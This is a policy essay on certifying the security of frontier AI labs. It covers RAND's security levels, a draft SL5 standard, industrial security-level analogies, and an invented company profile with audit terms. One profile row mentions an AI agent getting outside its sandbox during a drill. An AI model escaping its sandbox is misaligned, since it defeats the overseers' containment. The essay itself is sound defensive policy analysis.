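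- **Buildings.** The SL5 network has to sit inside "Red Zones", modelled on the rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence. These have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and no windows unless safety codes require them. A company can't quickly add all this to a finished office.
- **Chips.** AI chips have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of this protection still depends on the computer's main processor. Chip makers have to build such features in before production, so AI companies have to ask for them while the next generation is still on the drawing board.
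- **Staff.** Only people with the highest of the five staff clearances may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Keeping one room staffed around the clock would take at least nine such people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. The company also has to screen each of them again every 13 months.

The Task Force turns the goal into controls by filling in blanks in SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that RAND also used for its SL3 controls. One control calls for entrances with two interlocking doors at locations that each organisation chooses. The draft specifies "all Red Zone entry and exit points", which an inspector can check by walking around the building. The Task Force chose this format because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and because the format shows only what SL5 adds. NIST has been working on similar additions for AI systems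 in general since August 2025.

The draft contains 43 controls, ten of which mostly refer readers to an existing NIST guide on supply chains. It also leaves some important details unspecified. One control tells companies to test whether data can be smuggled out but doesn't set how often, so a company that tested once every ten years would comply with the letter of the draft. Later versions may fix this, since the Task Force describes the draft as partial and expects to refine it significantly.

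Training one model at several sites is a harder problem. The draft keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", the most isolated parts of the network, each of which has to fit in a single building. Any transfer too big for the enclave's upload limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. If the limit is low enough that stealing the weights would take years, the company's own uploads of the same size would take just as long. An update to a model during training can be about as large as the model, so the company would have to courier drives between sites or train everything in one place.

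The Task Force asks whether any long-distance connection can be made secure enough against a state to avoid this. Companies choosing data centre sites now can't wait for the answer, so the draft's guidance is least certain on one of the earliest decisions they have to make.

The 2028 or 2029 date may also be too late. The Task Force mainly has in mind a lab that has almost fully automated its AI research. Such a lab could afford an isolated network because it would earn more from its own research than from serving customers. But the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only one or two years from building its successors on its own. On its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force considers it likely that, by default, labs will automate AI research before anyone reaches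 SL5.

### A national sprint

Nevo argues that companies won't reach the higher security levels without the government. A company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't, and it bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in wartime, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

He proposes a two-to-three-year programme, led by the White House, to improve hardware, software, staff vetting and facilities. The government would begin with small data centres that run models but don't train them. RAND's 2026 design for secure inference data centres would suit this stage. The government would then build full-scale SL5 facilities for tens of billions of dollars and operate them in partnership with industry, as it does with its national laboratories.

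Nevo, like the Task Force, wants to create an option. He wants the US to have the tools ready without necessarily using them, and argues that this wouldn't itself slow AI progress. The tools would still be expensive if nobody used them, but building prototypes first would limit the waste.

Under the plan, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would also attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using software flaws that are not publicly known. No commercial testing firm could imitate a state as well. But showing that fewer than 2 per cent of operations succeed would require roughly 150 failed attempts, which would take more than 37 years at four a year, so the exercises couldn't support a certificate.

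### What a certificate has to do

A buyer or regulator relies on a certificate instead of doing its own investigation, so a certificate has to meet stricter conditions than a vocabulary or a plan. Two competent assessors should reach the same verdict. The certificate should identify the models, sites and attackers it covers, and the date of the evidence. Someone outside the company should do the checking, and it should be possible to withdraw the certificate when attackers improve.

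| Condition | RAND's 2024 levels | Draft *SL5 Standard* |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Partly: update deadlines are exact, but the "elite" red team is open to interpretation | Partly: the rules for doors and walls are exact, but companies set their own upload limits |
| Scoped | Weights only, but a claim need not name the models or sites | Many assets, but the building rules depend on which threats a company prioritises |
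| Dated | No date needed for a claim | The draft has a version number, but a claim needs no date |
| Checked by outsiders | Outsiders test the system from SL2 upwards, but nobody awards the level | The company's own security chief or site manager approves the building |
| Withdrawn when attackers improve | Nobody has the authority | Nobody has the authority |

Neither scale is ready to be used for certification, and neither is presented as ready. RAND calls it a "challenging and even controversial task" to assess accurately which real systems conform. Its 262 controls for SL3 probably come closest to allowing repeatable assessments, and its more descriptive levels for research insights are further from that. The Task Force asks whether a company's approval of its own buildings gives anyone meaningful assurance.

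Outside assessors don't solve the problem if the company chooses them. Suppose a company falls short of SL3, and 80 per cent of audits would discover this. If it can hire five firms in secret and publish only a favourable result, it has a 67 per cent chance of getting one. A simple remedy would be for companies to register every audit before it starts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading AI companies, includes an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay, and on alternatives.

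The people who know the subject best are also rarely independent. Jason Clinton of Anthropic and two former Google employees, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, contributed to both RAND's 2024 report and the Task Force's draft. Their help probably made both documents more realistic, and neither document implies that they endorse everything in it. But a certification scheme would need assessors with similar knowledge whose employers have no stake in the result.

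Certificates also go out of date. If offensive ability doubles every four months, as the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly estimates, it doubles three times during a one-year certificate. Standards usually change far more slowly. *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from the industry alliance ISAGCA, reports a five-year cycle for updating ISA/IEC standards, long enough for fifteen doublings at that rate. In June 2025 the guide still listed a 2013 edition of the part that defines the security levels.

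Withdrawing a certificate also alerts attackers that the company has a problem. It would be safer for certificates to lapse automatically, say every six months, and be renewed at irregular intervals. Then outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a company had failed a test or was still waiting for one.

### Levels for factories

ISA/IEC 62443 has already dealt with some of these problems. Under this standard, the owner of a plant divides it into zones, groups of equipment with similar risks, and gives each zone its own level. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, a chip maker's manual, distinguishes three kinds of level:

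- The **target level** is what the owner's risk assessment calls for.
- The **capability level** is what a component or subsystem can provide.
- The **achieved level** is what the installed system actually provides. The owner checks that it is at least as high as the target.

Suppose a water company sets a target of SL3 for its pumps and buys controllers with a capability of SL3, but the installer leaves the default passwords in place. The achieved level may be only SL1, yet the supplier can still truthfully advertise SL3. A certificate can mislead in the same way. The part of the standard that lists technical requirements defines only capability levels, and target and achieved levels are outside its scope (IEC, 2019, European edition).

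These terms make AI companies' claims clearer. Google's recommendation of SL4 for its riskiest future models is a target. A chip's ability to keep weights encrypted in memory is a capability. The reports that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 are about achieved levels. A company could truthfully report a target of SL4 and an achieved level of SL2.

The industrial standard also rates seven requirements separately. The IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the example of a zone rated (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3):

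| Requirement | Level |
|---|---|
| Identifying and authenticating users | 3 |
| Controlling what users may do | 3 |
| Integrity of the system | 3 |
| Confidentiality of data | 1 |
| Restricting data flows | 2 |
| Responding to events in time | 1 |
| Availability | 3 |

If the owner had to give one number, the cautious choice would be the lowest, SL1, but that would not show that the zone meets SL3 on four requirements. The average, about 2.3, would not show the weak response to attacks. The low rating for confidentiality may be reasonable, because an attacker who reads the pressure in a pipe does much less harm than one who changes it. For model weights, confidentiality would usually matter more than integrity.

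The standard also lets owners use "compensating countermeasures". If an old machine can't meet a requirement directly, the owner can protect it in another way and still reach the level. A similar rule would help AI companies that share RAND's goals but don't use its exact measures, as long as they had to state what they did instead.

The comparison has limits. Factories around the world use similar controllers, so assessors can learn from many cases, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models. The IEC also describes a certification programme for products and suppliers. A supplier can sell the same certified product to thousands of customers, but each AI lab's systems are different and change constantly.

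### A worked security profile

An AI company could apply the same idea by publishing a profile instead of a single level. Here is one for an invented company, Larkspur:

| Asset | Target | Achieved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of unreleased models | WSL4 by the end of 2028 | WSL3 | A red team with employee logins failed to copy the weights in 12 weeks. The chips support confidential computing, but Larkspur hasn't switched it on |
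| Weights of the public chatbot | WSL3 | WSL2 | The red team got part of the weights out through an old research tool |
| Research insights | ISL3 for three training methods, ISL2 for the rest | ISL2 | Only one of the three methods has its own compartment |
| Integrity | No accepted scale | No number | Running models match the signed versions. Auditors repeated 5 per cent of the last training run and found no tampering, but can't rule out poisoned public data |
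| Deployment | No accepted scale | No number | Safeguards also run during internal tests. In the last drill, staff took nine hours to notice an agent outside its sandbox |

The profile also needs some terms:

- **Exclusions:** Larkspur's home government, distillation, and two rented data centres that the assessors couldn't visit.
- **Assessor:** an outside firm that Larkspur paid, with access to code and staff for 14 weeks. Larkspur registered the audit in advance and hired no other firm that year.
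- **Date:** evidence up to 31 August 2027. The profile lapses after six months, or sooner if Larkspur moves the weights to new sites.

Larkspur's press office could reduce this profile to "independent experts confirm SL3", which would be true of only one row. The full profile shows what that summary leaves out. A government worried about a dangerous unreleased model would read the first row and then ask about the two data centres. A hospital that wants to buy the chatbot would learn more from the last row than from any of the levels.

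Publishing the whole profile would help thieves by telling them about the old research tool. Larkspur could give the full version to regulators and important customers, and immediately publish the levels, exclusions and dates, leaving the tool out of the public version until it is repaired. It shouldn't hide the exclusions, because without them nobody can tell what the levels mean.

### Arguments instead of grades

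The evidence column is still only a summary. An assurance case, a method that engineers use for dangerous systems, goes further by setting out a structured argument that a system is secure enough. It starts with one claim, breaks this down into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Larkspur might claim that a criminal group would need more than a year to copy its best model. This depends on four smaller claims:

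1. All copies of the weights are on the guarded servers.
2. The upload limit holds even if the group controls those servers.
3. Nobody can carry a storage device out of the building.
4. The group can't get enough of the model by compressing it.

If the four claims are independent and each is 90 per cent likely to be true, there is only a 66 per cent chance that all of them are true. Unlike a security level, a list of the claims lets a reader see this and identify the claim with the weakest evidence.

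The weakness of an assurance case is that the company chooses the argument and may overlook an attack. The four claims above, for example, don't rule out a bribed engineer who raises the upload limit. An assessor could check for such gaps by going through RAND's 38 attack vectors and asking where the argument covers each one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a related scale, AI Assurance Levels, which, unlike RAND's, grades the assurance that an audit provides. This adds another set of numbered levels that people could confuse with the others.

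### Who wants certification

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that the US treats AI labs as ordinary businesses when they are strategic sites, like nuclear facilities. He wants rules that depend on how dangerous a model is. Low-risk models would remain unregulated, while the riskiest would need government-audited data centres and staff with federal clearance. Congress has taken a smaller step by ordering a security framework for AI contractors, which could make meeting a security level a condition of selling to the government.

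Arnold attributes the opposing view to labs and their lobbyists, innovation-minded policymakers and some conservatives. They say companies already have strong reasons to protect their technology, and that heavy rules would slow the US in its race with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a middle position, a law requiring companies to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold replies that disclosure can't stop a foreign intelligence service.

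The opponents are right that companies want to protect their models, but this incentive is probably not enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft would cost a company $1 billion and everybody else $20 billion, and that a $100 million measure would make the theft 5 percentage points less likely. On average, the measure would save the company $50 million and everybody else $1 billion, so the company has no financial reason to pay for it.

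This is a good argument for some public intervention, but not necessarily for certificates. Subsidies or the government facilities that Nevo proposes could also pay for the measure. The best argument against certificates is the Common Criteria, which some insiders came to see as paperwork.

The case for certification is strongest at SL2. Experts largely agreed on the measures, outsiders can check most of them cheaply, and a company that can't manage them has little excuse. At SL3, assessors would also have to judge how well a company handles its own insiders, which is harder but feasible with good access. At SL4, the certifier would have to take a side in a dispute among RAND's experts about what stops state attackers. At SL5, there is nothing to certify yet, so companies and governments are better off using the level as a plan.
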